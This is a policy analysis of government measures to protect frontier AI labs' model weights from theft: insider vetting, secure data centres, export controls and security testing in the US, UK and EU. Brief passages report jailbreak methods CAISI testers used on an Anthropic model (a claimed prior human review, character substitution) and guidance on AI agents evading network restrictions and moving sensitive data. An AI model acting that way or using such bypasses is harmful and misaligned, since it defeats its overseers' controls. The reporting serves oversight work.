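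Officials described the OpenAI case in broader terms than the charge. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications and a serious threat to national security. Clayton, speaking the day after his Super Intelligence Force first met, said the case showed "the lengths that people will go to" to catch up with the United States. Frudd reports that at that meeting the Force outlined a plan to carry out the September accord with technology companies, commissioned a risk study, set up committees and arranged regular reports on jobs. Frudd's list does not include vetting, and by 4 December no agency had announced a vetting measure in response to the case.

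Vetting might not have helped. Alfozan had worked at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2025 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*), so an employer's check would probably have found an ordinary career. Clearance investigators would have asked about his contact with a foreign royal family, but as a non-citizen he would not normally have qualified for a clearance. The contact might also have been only a job offer from home. OpenAI says it identified him after the event by using its own models to study the device. That sort of work belongs to an insider-threat programme, and a camera in the conference room might have helped as much as a longer vetting questionnaire.

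### S. 5601 and the Pentagon's suppliers

On 29 September, the day before OpenAI found the recorder, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill would order the Pentagon to write reporting rules and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

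The bill applies only to companies that meet two tests. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company must hold or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did. The bill can therefore cover a contractor that has never trained a frontier model but builds its product on someone else's. It doesn't cover a lab that neither holds nor seeks Pentagon contracts, however valuable the lab's model weights are.

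The Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to issue the regulations. Covered companies would then have to do the following:

- With any bid, describe their policies on personnel vetting, insider threats, access controls, supply chains and the prevention of theft of or tampering with models and weights. They must also report known or suspected material incidents, such as espionage or sabotage.
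- Recertify the information at least every 90 days.
- Notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that presents an acute national security risk. The Secretary of Defense then has seven days to inform the armed services committees of Congress.

If these rules had applied to OpenAI and the recorder had counted as an acute risk, the company would have had to notify the Pentagon by 3 October. The committees would have heard by 10 October, a day after the arrest. Under existing arrangements, OpenAI could decide whom to tell, and it told the FBI.

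The 90-day rule would require companies to recertify what they had told the Pentagon, but not to check every employee again each time. The bill sets no minimum standard for vetting, so it requires only disclosure, although the Pentagon could presumably consider a poor answer before awarding a contract.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and had shown no public sign of moving further by 4 December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold the new Senate 56 to 44, so Gillibrand could reintroduce the bill as a member of the majority.

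The annual defence bill offers a quicker route, and a House member had already tried it with a milder proposal. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Jackson (2026) proposed in June that the Pentagon give its AI contractors guidance on insider threats. The guidance would identify which roles and systems need extra protection, and recommend checks based on how sensitive a person's access is. The amendment explicitly makes adoption voluntary. Even so, it is closer than the main reporting rules of S. 5601 to what Nevo wanted, because the government would recommend how labs should vet people rather than ask them how they do it.

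Banks also wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director on 7 October, asking the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the labs already had and where the gaps were, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited the conviction in January of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. This was almost certainly Linwei Ding, whom prosecutors had accused of taking Google's AI secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China. Google hired Ding in 2019, and the alleged copying began in 2022, so even a perfect check at hiring could have missed it.

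Existing American policy goes no further than NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that permits agencies to help willing labs with vetting as part of the partnerships in section 4(c). The United States therefore counts as "ordered", as it did for briefings, though that rating is generous because agencies may leave vetting help out of the partnerships. S. 5601 and the House amendment each count as "proposed".

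### Intelligence officers on the payroll

The labs have hired people who used to do security work for the government. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises these details, several of which come from a *Financial Times* investigation.

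In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that applicants with false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. At Meta, the staff who build its most advanced models work in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

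Former intelligence officers know how a foreign service approaches a target and how to recognize a fake work history, and labs can hire them without an act of Congress. But officers lose access to government files when they leave, so a former CIA officer at Anthropic who suspects an applicant can make careful enquiries but can't look up whether the applicant has met a known foreign spy.

### The United Kingdom

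An AI lab cannot use Britain's national security vetting only to protect its own model weights. United Kingdom Security Vetting, the government body that runs most checks, requires a sponsor for each application, usually a government department or a company whose staff need clearance for government work. Google DeepMind might get an engineer cleared for a classified contract, but it couldn't request clearance for her just because she can copy Gemini's weights.

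If the UK government opened its vetting system to labs, it would suit an international workforce better than the American system would. Foreign nationals can obtain a Security Check, the middle level of clearance, usually after living in the UK for about five years. Existing staff and contractors who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent panel, but job applicants can't. The government already vets workers in the civil nuclear industry, which is a precedent for extending checks to private companies whose work it considers sensitive.

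For now, British labs must rely on their own checks. The Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, which makes it stricter than Title VII, but it also allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security. That exception doesn't explicitly require a government programme, so a British lab may have somewhat more room than an American one to write its own rules, though it would still have to convince a tribunal that they were proportionate. The NPSA publishes advice on screening and insider risk for any employer but offers no public programme for vetting lab staff, and the UK's grade is "none".

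### The European Union

The EU leaves security clearances to its member states, and no EU body vets the staff of private AI labs. Data protection law also makes background checks by employers harder than in the United States. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company can process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it, so a lab with offices in Paris and Berlin has to follow two sets of national rules.

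The EU could extend an existing law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, which requires member states to set conditions under which operators of essential services can request background checks on people in sensitive roles. The directive's list of sectors does not include frontier labs. It includes data centres under digital infrastructure, but the directive exempts that sector from its background-check provisions. The EU's code of practice for AI developers leaves labs to carry out its insider-threat measures themselves, without access to government records. The EU's grade for help with vetting is therefore "none".

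France has a national scheme closer to what Nevo had in mind. Research sites, including private ones, can become restricted zones, and a ministry gives its opinion on people who ask for access. A French lab could use the scheme to protect its research methods as well as its model weights.

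## Secure sites for AI computing

A thief can steal a lab's model weights from a data centre over the network, by carrying out a storage drive, or with help from a supplier who tampered with the equipment before delivery. Aschenbrenner proposed cutting the data centre off from outside networks, which mainly guards against remote theft. Nevo judged that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model while meeting SL5, and that nobody was likely to build one without government support.

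### The five parts of the sprint

The building is only one part of Nevo's sprint toward SL5, which divides the work into five:

- **Software.** The NSA and CISA would give labs better techniques for finding flaws in their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools that rewrite insecure programs, and methods for proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended.
- **Hardware.** The government would help manufacturers build military anti-tampering technology into ordinary equipment and would fund research on more secure chips. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware comes from, part by part. The government might then list trusted suppliers or stockpile critical components, as it does with oil.
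- **People.** This part contains the screening process and access controls, along with protection for staff who receive threats.
- **Facilities.** The government would study, test and then build data centres that meet SL5.
- **Operations.** The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and the login details of real employees. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The threat briefings also belong to this part.

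The facilities part has three stages. First, CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, what it would have to contain and whether any existing site could be converted. One of the two departments would then pay for small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so even a small site could do useful work for government customers while its staff learned what goes wrong. In the last stage, the government would build full-scale sites with private partners. The government would own these sites and companies would help operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

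The estimate of tens of billions of dollars covers only this last stage. Nevo does not estimate the cost of the study, the pilots or the other four parts, and he gives no separate dates for the stages. Two to three years seems short for a study, then a round of pilots, then a project of that size. It is more plausible as the time needed to develop the tools, and developing them may be enough for the "optionality" he wants.

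IFP says the pilots could also serve as emergency sites for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. A lab might finish a model, discover that it is exceptionally good at hacking, and move it to a pilot site within days. The move would protect the weights from then on, but it would not help if someone had already copied them during their months in an ordinary data centre.

Government ownership would relieve labs of a cost that puts them at a disadvantage to their rivals, but they might not welcome it. A lab would depend on one of its largest customers for the building where it trained its most valuable product, even during a dispute with that customer over how the military used the model.

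### Why security has to come before construction

Some weaknesses in a data centre are as hard to remove after construction as those built into the new US embassy in Moscow. The United States stopped work on the embassy in 1985 after finding that Soviet builders had put listening devices into the structure. American workers eventually removed the top two floors and built four secure ones in their place, and the building opened in 2000.

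Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, and an eavesdropper close enough to pick them up can sometimes work out what the equipment is processing. RAND includes this in its list of possible attacks. The usual defences are shielding, which depends on how thick the walls are, and distance from the fence, which a company can't increase if it has built right up to the edge of its plot.

Designers also need to know whether a site will train models, run them or do both before they decide how to connect it. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Over a link that carries ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy them out in about 13 minutes. If the hardware physically limits the link to one megabit a second, the same theft takes about three months, during which someone may notice. A one-megabit link can still carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough to answer many users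 at once. But it would be far too slow for spreading one training run across several buildings, because the buildings would have to exchange enormous amounts of data constantly.

Hardware has the longest lead time. A large site opens with tens of thousands of chips, plus power supplies and network switches from suppliers in many countries. Checking them after that would mean taking apart a working cluster. Some protections, such as keeping data encrypted while a chip processes it, are possible only if the manufacturer designed the chip to support them.

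A lab can still improve an existing site by adding guards and cameras, restricting who can reach the weights and paying outsiders to test its defences. Those steps might stop most criminals, and Nevo wants the feasibility study to consider converting existing sites before anyone rules that out. But a government that wants sites protected against attacks by states has the most influence, at the lowest cost, while a company is still asking for land, power or permission to build.

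### Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on their land, if possible, where companies could build data centres for frontier AI. Companies would compete for leases, and the departments were to announce the winners by 30 June 2025. Construction was to start by 1 January 2026, and the sites were to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

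Security came into the process at four points:

- **Application.** Companies had to submit a plan for "lab-security measures", including rules on who and what could enter the site.
- **Selection.** The departments had to consider each applicant's security measures and its ability to carry them out, as one of 16 criteria.
- **Lease.** Tenants had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and these explicitly covered model weights. Tenants also had to report where their money came from and keep out investors whom either department considered a security risk.
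- **Regulation.** Within a year, the Defense Department had to issue rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. The Energy Department was to impose much the same rules on its own land.

This was the closest the United States came to what Aschenbrenner and Nevo wanted for labs' own models. A lab would have had to explain its security measures before it got the land, and the lease would have bound it for as long as it stayed.

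The order still had large gaps. It covered only federal land, so a lab could avoid its terms by building on private land. The two departments could omit any lease term they thought did not serve national security or the public interest. The Commerce Department was to choose from existing technical standards, and none existed for SL5. For hardware, the order cited the high-impact level of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. That level covers sensitive but unclassified government data. Tenants also had to pay all costs, including market value for the land, so the order offered none of the public money that Nevo thought an SL5 site would need.

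In April 2025, under President Trump, the Energy Department asked companies for their views on 16 possible sites. Trump revoked the order three months later, and no lab signed a lease on its terms.

### Executive Order 14318

Trump replaced the Biden order on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which revokes it in Section 4. The new order keeps the idea of offering federal land to data centres but drops all four security steps. It contains no lab-security plan, no lease term about weights and no limit on investors. The hardware rules, which were not due for another six months, lost their legal basis.

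The nearest thing to a surviving condition applies to military bases, where the defence secretary may lease land "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping the military's own people and equipment safe, so a base commander could use the phrase to refuse a tenant whose visitors might endanger the base. A lab on a base would probably benefit from the fence and guards, but the phrase does not require the lab to protect its model weights from its own technicians or from hackers.

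The new order also directs the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. A data centre qualifies if it "protects national security", adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or has a sponsor that commits at least $500 million. Most frontier data centres would qualify on size alone, regardless of their security. The new order sets no security conditions. The Biden order it replaced did, but offered no money. Either could have been the basis of a programme like Nevo's if it had combined funding with security conditions.

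Agencies may still include security requirements in individual leases. The day after the new order, the Energy Department named four sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It could include the Biden terms in its leases there, but no presidential order now requires it to. The security conditions for sites where labs train their own models therefore count as "withdrawn".

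### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's officials had also tried to regulate sites abroad. On 13 January 2025, the day before the order on federal land, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, expanded the controls on advanced chips and placed the first American export control on model weights.

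The control covered unpublished model weights if training had used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only the largest training runs were near that threshold at the time. A lab needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, including Britain. Published weights were exempt because anyone can download them.

BIS argued in the rule that advanced models could help people without expert training to build chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also thought these models could do a lot of good if used by approved organisations "operating under secure conditions". The rule's security terms followed from that view. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule updated a scheme under which a data centre abroad could win general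 approval to receive advanced chips. It also set new security requirements for storing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A company wanting to build in the Gulf would have had a strong reason to design its site around those requirements, because it might not get the chips otherwise.

An export control can limit how many copies of a model a lab puts in places where a foreign government could force its way in, but it does not stop thieves, who would ignore the licence requirement. Aschenbrenner had warned in 2024 against building the largest clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships. The rule was less useful for the most important sites, because American labs train most of their models in the United States, and a lab that kept its chips and weights there was not exporting them.

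Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It promised a formal notice and, later, a replacement. The announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations, so until a formal notice takes effect, a later administration could in principle start enforcing it. The grade is still "withdrawn" because no company ever had to meet the rule's main requirements.

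Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security wrote that the rescission foreshadowed a move from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it (CNAS, 2025). The export programme in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) fits her description. It offers government support for selling complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries, in deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The plan does not set out those requirements, so they could turn out to be as strict as the old ones.

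Horizon reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. It didn't need the Diffusion Rule to do this. The restriction determined who could use the model but didn't affect security at the building that housed it.

### Data centres for the government's own work

The Action Plan came out on the same day as Executive Order 14318, and on one point it was as ambitious as Nevo. It called for data centres "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. This closely matches RAND's description of the attacker SL5 should stop. The plan also asked NIST to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on new technical standards for such sites, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action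 Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025).

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, however, called for high-security data centres for "Military and Intelligence Community Usage". For commercial sites, the plan concentrated on the supply chain, calling for AI infrastructure free of hardware and software from foreign adversaries. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* said this might lead to new Commerce Department rules banning certain foreign equipment from data centres. Such a ban would address one of the problems that is hardest to fix after construction, but it wouldn't stop a spy employed at the site or a hacker who found a flaw in American software.

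NSPM-11 turned part of the plan into an instruction. Section 4(b) gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to draw up a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. They had to work with the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. The roadmap "should include" commissioning advanced AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", as well as a range for testing AI in national security work.

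The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the memorandum is "driving the buildout" of high-security facilities. But the roadmap is only a plan, and the memorandum sets no date for opening a site and no security level that a site must reach. It could lead to something similar to Nevo's pilots, which were also meant to run models for government clients. The recommendation's grade is "ordered" for now.

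The Energy Department is an obvious candidate to build these sites. Horizon notes that its national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. The laboratories also already have the public ownership and outside management that Nevo proposed for full-scale sites.

A secure government site does little to protect the companies that supply its models. Suppose a lab installs a copy of its best model in a building that meets SL5, so that intelligence analysts can use it. The lab trained the model in a commercial data centre and serves its other customers from ten more. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights will try those eleven data centres instead. The attacks RAND describes include targeting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a lab's commercial business routinely produces such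 copies.

The government site protects whatever exists only there, including the analysts' questions and any version of the model that the agencies have trained further on secret material. It also makes it harder for an enemy to tamper with the copy the military relies on or shut it down in a crisis. These are good reasons to build it, but protecting the lab's own weights would require conditions on the commercial sites, such as those in the Biden order. The partnerships in section 4(c) of NSPM-11 may include help with data centre security for willing companies. This is the only part of the memorandum that could apply to commercial sites.

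The United States therefore needs two grades for secure sites:

| Measure | Whose models the site would hold | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Lease terms in Executive Order 14141 | Labs' own, on federal land | Withdrawn |
| Security terms in the AI Diffusion Rule | Any company's, at approved sites abroad | Withdrawn |
| Ban on foreign adversaries' equipment, in the Action Plan | Labs' own, anywhere in the country | Proposed |
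| High-security facilities under section 4(b) of NSPM-11 | Those the military and intelligence agencies use | Ordered |

The grade is "ordered" for government work. It is "withdrawn" for the sites where companies train their own models, because the broader conditions no longer apply and the proposed ban covers only one route into a data centre.

### The United Kingdom

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a category that also includes power stations and water supplies. A team of officials watches for threats to the sector, and operators get priority help from the security agencies and the emergency services in incidents such as attacks or power cuts. But the designation covers all data centres, whether they hold bank records or model weights, and it does not require operators to build anything differently. The Cyber Security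 and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, deals with operators' legal duties.

The NCSC and the NPSA also publish joint voluntary guidance on data centre security for owners and their customers. It covers physical protection, staff, suppliers and computer networks, and a lab planning a British site could consult it before design begins.

Britain's closest equivalent to the federal sites is the AI Growth Zone, an area where the government helps developers get planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid. The government announced the zones in January 2025 and chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. When it invited other areas to apply, it looked mainly for land and power, with at least 500 megawatts available by 2030, and did not require applicants to show that a site could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

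Ministers have some power over who owns the sites. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government before they take control of certain companies in AI or data infrastructure, and ministers can block a deal or attach conditions. These powers resemble the investor limits in the Biden order, but they also apply to sites on private land. They can keep a hostile state from buying a data centre, but they do not prevent it from bribing a technician who works there.

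Culham would be a good place for the government to require more security, since the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, owns the site and could put security terms in a lease. The agreement with a developer may contain unpublished security terms. The published criteria do not require security against attacks by states for either a place in the programme or the help that comes with it, so the UK's grade is "none".

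### The European Union

The European Commission wants up to five AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training advanced models, each with about 100,000 of the latest chips. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for them, and an informal call that spring drew 76 expressions of interest. Because the EU would provide money before construction, it has the kind of influence over design that the Biden order, which came without funding, was meant to give the United States.

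The Commission has used that influence mostly to pursue sovereignty, by which it means relying less on American cloud companies. Some sovereignty measures also improve security. EuroHPC, the joint body that buys the EU's supercomputers, can exclude suppliers from outside the EU on security grounds, which lowers the risk of tampered equipment. But a gigafactory that a European company owns and runs under European law can still have a badly configured network, and Russian or Chinese hackers could enter that network as easily as an American one with the same flaw.

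Bidders must address cybersecurity as well as energy use, financing and access for researchers, but the programme has no public requirement that a site withstand attackers at SL4 or SL5, so the EU's grade is "none". The EU could add such a requirement more easily than the United States, where someone would have to restore conditions that the president has revoked. The Commission and the host countries could write a security level into each site's funding agreement before construction starts.

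## Security standards, testing and technical help from government

Before a funding agreement can require a site to withstand attackers at SL4, someone must write down what that involves and be able to check the result. RAND did not intend its lists as a compliance standard, and few labs employ people who have broken into foreign networks for a government. Anthropic wanted NIST to write the standards. Nevo wanted public money for research that no single company would fund, and he and Aschenbrenner both wanted the NSA to test labs' defences regularly by attacking them.

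Banks already go through attacks of this sort under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which dates from 2014. Testers study how real criminals and states break into banks, then try the same methods on a bank's live systems. The bank and its regulators see which methods worked, and the bank agrees a plan to fix the weaknesses. An AI lab could run a similar exercise, but to imitate the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, the testers would need skills and tools that few people outside intelligence agencies have.

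### Testing a model and testing a lab

Governments have tested a lot of AI since 2023, but almost none of the testing they have made public examines whether a lab can keep its model weights from being stolen. In a capability test, a government team with early access to a new model might ask it to find flaws in software, plan a break-in and explain how to make a nerve agent. The team learns how good the model is at hacking and chemistry, but if it worked through the same kind of connection that customers use, it learns nothing about who can copy the weights.

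A security test would target the lab's defences and barely involve the model. The team would send phishing emails to the lab's engineers, look for an unpatched server, try to get into the data centre and try to steal the model file. A lab can do well on one test and badly on the other. It might guard an unremarkable model well, or keep the world's best hacking model on a server that fifty contractors can reach.

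Capability tests do help with security in one respect, because they show how much a thief would gain from stealing a model and therefore how well it should be protected. Anthropic's submission to the White House recommended, under separate headings, that the government be able to test powerful models for national security risks and that it help secure the labs.

People often use "red-teaming" to mean attacking a lab's network, testing a model's capabilities, or trying to talk a model out of its own restrictions, which is usually called jailbreaking. A jailbreak lets an outsider misuse a model through its normal interface but doesn't give them the weights. These different uses make official documents hard to interpret. For example, section 4(c) of NSPM-11 permits "joint AI red-team exercises" with willing companies, which could mean any of the three.

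### Written guidance and the playbook

In April 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, published guidance on deploying AI systems securely. To protect model weights, it recommends keeping them in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing secrets. It also recommends hardening the interfaces through which software can read the weights.

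The NSA wrote this guidance mainly for organisations that run AI systems someone else has built. Much of the advice would also suit a lab, but a lab has harder problems, such as protecting weights that hundreds of researchers need to work on every day. The NSA also does not say which attackers the measures would stop, so a lab could follow all the guidance without knowing whether it had reached SL2 or SL4.

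The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in June 2025, aimed at labs directly. It told the AI Security Center to write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft by foreign states. The playbook had to cover:

- weak points at AI data centres and developers
- the components and information that would most help an adversary
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks
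- the levels of security that would need substantial government involvement

The last item is the question RAND raised about SL5. The bill provided for a playbook with a classified part for intelligence and detailed methods, and general advice for the public. It gave the NSA no power to regulate. Congress appears to have put a version of the requirement into the intelligence part of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The playbook counts as "ordered" while the NSA is writing it and would become "voluntary" once labs could use it.

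NIST has also done some of what Anthropic requested. In August 2025 it proposed AI-specific versions of its main catalogue of security controls, including one for AI developers. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies but voluntary for private labs.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, orders something closer to a compulsory standard, but for government agencies rather than labs. Section 5(e) gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop a joint strategy and guidance that "establishes baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise". The memorandum defines that enterprise as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Four senior officials must review the guidance before it is published. Section 5(f) adds standard methods for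 testing AI systems, including high-security ones, for the government's use.

The memorandum defines AI security broadly enough to include model weights, covering the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from the chips to the applications and from design to deployment. But agencies would be applying this definition to their own systems, so its requirements would most likely reach labs through contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, expects agencies to turn the memorandum's main policies into contract requirements. A contract could require a lab to protect the copy of a model it delivers to the Pentagon, but not the commercial cluster where it trained the model.

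In October 2026 the NSA, CISA, NIST's AI centre and others issued joint guidance that addresses organisations training and evaluating models. Its ten practices cover how to prepare for, recognise, contain and report what the agencies call control incidents, in which AI agents take significant actions outside the user's intent. NSA (2026) gives examples such as agents getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data to systems where it does not belong and exploiting flaws to gain access.

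Some of this guidance would also help against theft. An agent that can move sensitive data out of a lab might be able to move weights, and the monitoring that catches the agent might also catch a human thief. But the guidance starts from the threat of a misbehaving agent. A foreign intelligence service could use an engineer's stolen password without any agent misbehaving, and it would try to avoid anything that looks like an incident.

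### Attacks on request and joint research

The partnerships in section 4(c) of NSPM-11 could provide the rest of what Aschenbrenner and Nevo wanted if the agencies use them to run test attacks on labs' networks and do joint research. By 4 December 2026, no agency had announced either under that section.

Labs that sell to the Pentagon can probably get some technical help already. The NSA offers defence contractors free services that block connections to known malicious addresses and look for weaknesses visible from the internet. These services would make an ordinary break-in harder, but they fall well short of the quarterly attacks by government hackers that Nevo described.

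A lab might also hesitate to invite those hackers in, since they would leave knowing in detail how to steal its most valuable product. CBEST addresses a similar worry by having banks hire approved private testers under the authorities' supervision. The same arrangement could work for labs up to about SL4, if enough private testers were skilled enough.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. Its first section includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

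1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified way to measure how capable AI models are in cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The NSA director decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
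3. **Access.** A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government may choose together which organisations get early access, partly so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore refuse to provide access or to choose partners jointly, but it can't refuse the designation. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

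The whole process concerns what a model can do and who may use it. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk in step 3, but as conditions on the access a developer gives the government. These conditions are sensible because each additional group with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of a leak. However, they don't cover the lab's own servers, where the weights are stored both before and after the government sees the model.

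The order does not attach a security requirement to the designation, though it easily could have. A foreign state has a strong reason to steal a model that the NSA judges to be exceptionally good at hacking, so the government could have asked the developer to meet SL3 or SL4 from the day of that judgment. Developers could even have started before training finished, because the order lets them ask about models still under development.

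The agencies have kept the framework they designed secret. They reportedly finished it in early August. The White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details, according to Semafor, whose columnist doubted that there was much to hide yet. He thought the guidelines would mostly give the government a head start on what was coming, which could be worth keeping private. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publishing a rough threshold of computing power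 or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

The programme's scope seems narrow, though little is known about it. According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He also wrote that the NSA deputy director's remarks that month did not establish that companies had begun supplying models through it. "Access" could range from using a model on the company's own service to running a copy inside a government network. The difference matters for security because only running a copy creates a second set of weights that could be stolen.

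### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre, was testing models well before the order. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). SecureWorld says every major American frontier lab now takes part, although its list omits Meta.

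The "security reviews" in that headline are mostly capability tests and jailbreak attempts. For example, CAISI's testers got past the safeguards on an Anthropic model by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both problems, which made the model harder to misuse but no harder to steal. SecureWorld's account of the assessments describes no attempt to break into a developer's network.

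Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what the models would do without them. Such a version would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the public one, so the testing creates a small security risk. The size of that risk depends on whether testers get the model's weights or only remote access.

The agreements are not backed by any enforcement power. Officials were not blocking releases when the agreements were announced, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Lawfare found that existing law allowed voluntary testing through CAISI but that the president's authority to compel it was unclear. CAISI also lacks a permanent legal basis, and its director, Collin Burns, was forced out after four days in 2026 over White House officials' concerns about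 his ties to Anthropic. In June a Republican senator wrote about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports were right, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether CAISI had also begun testing labs' defences.

### Whether voluntary access has become licensing

The administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the practical effect was wider, forcing both models out of public use.

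OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks later, on 26 June, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded the same from the order itself in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

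OpenAI cooperated but said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had called the order an important step when it came out, and that Anthropic and Google had also welcomed it.

Lawyers have criticized the order for opposite reasons. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A mandatory permit system would have needed authority from Congress. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order set up a reasonable structure but should have made it compulsory.

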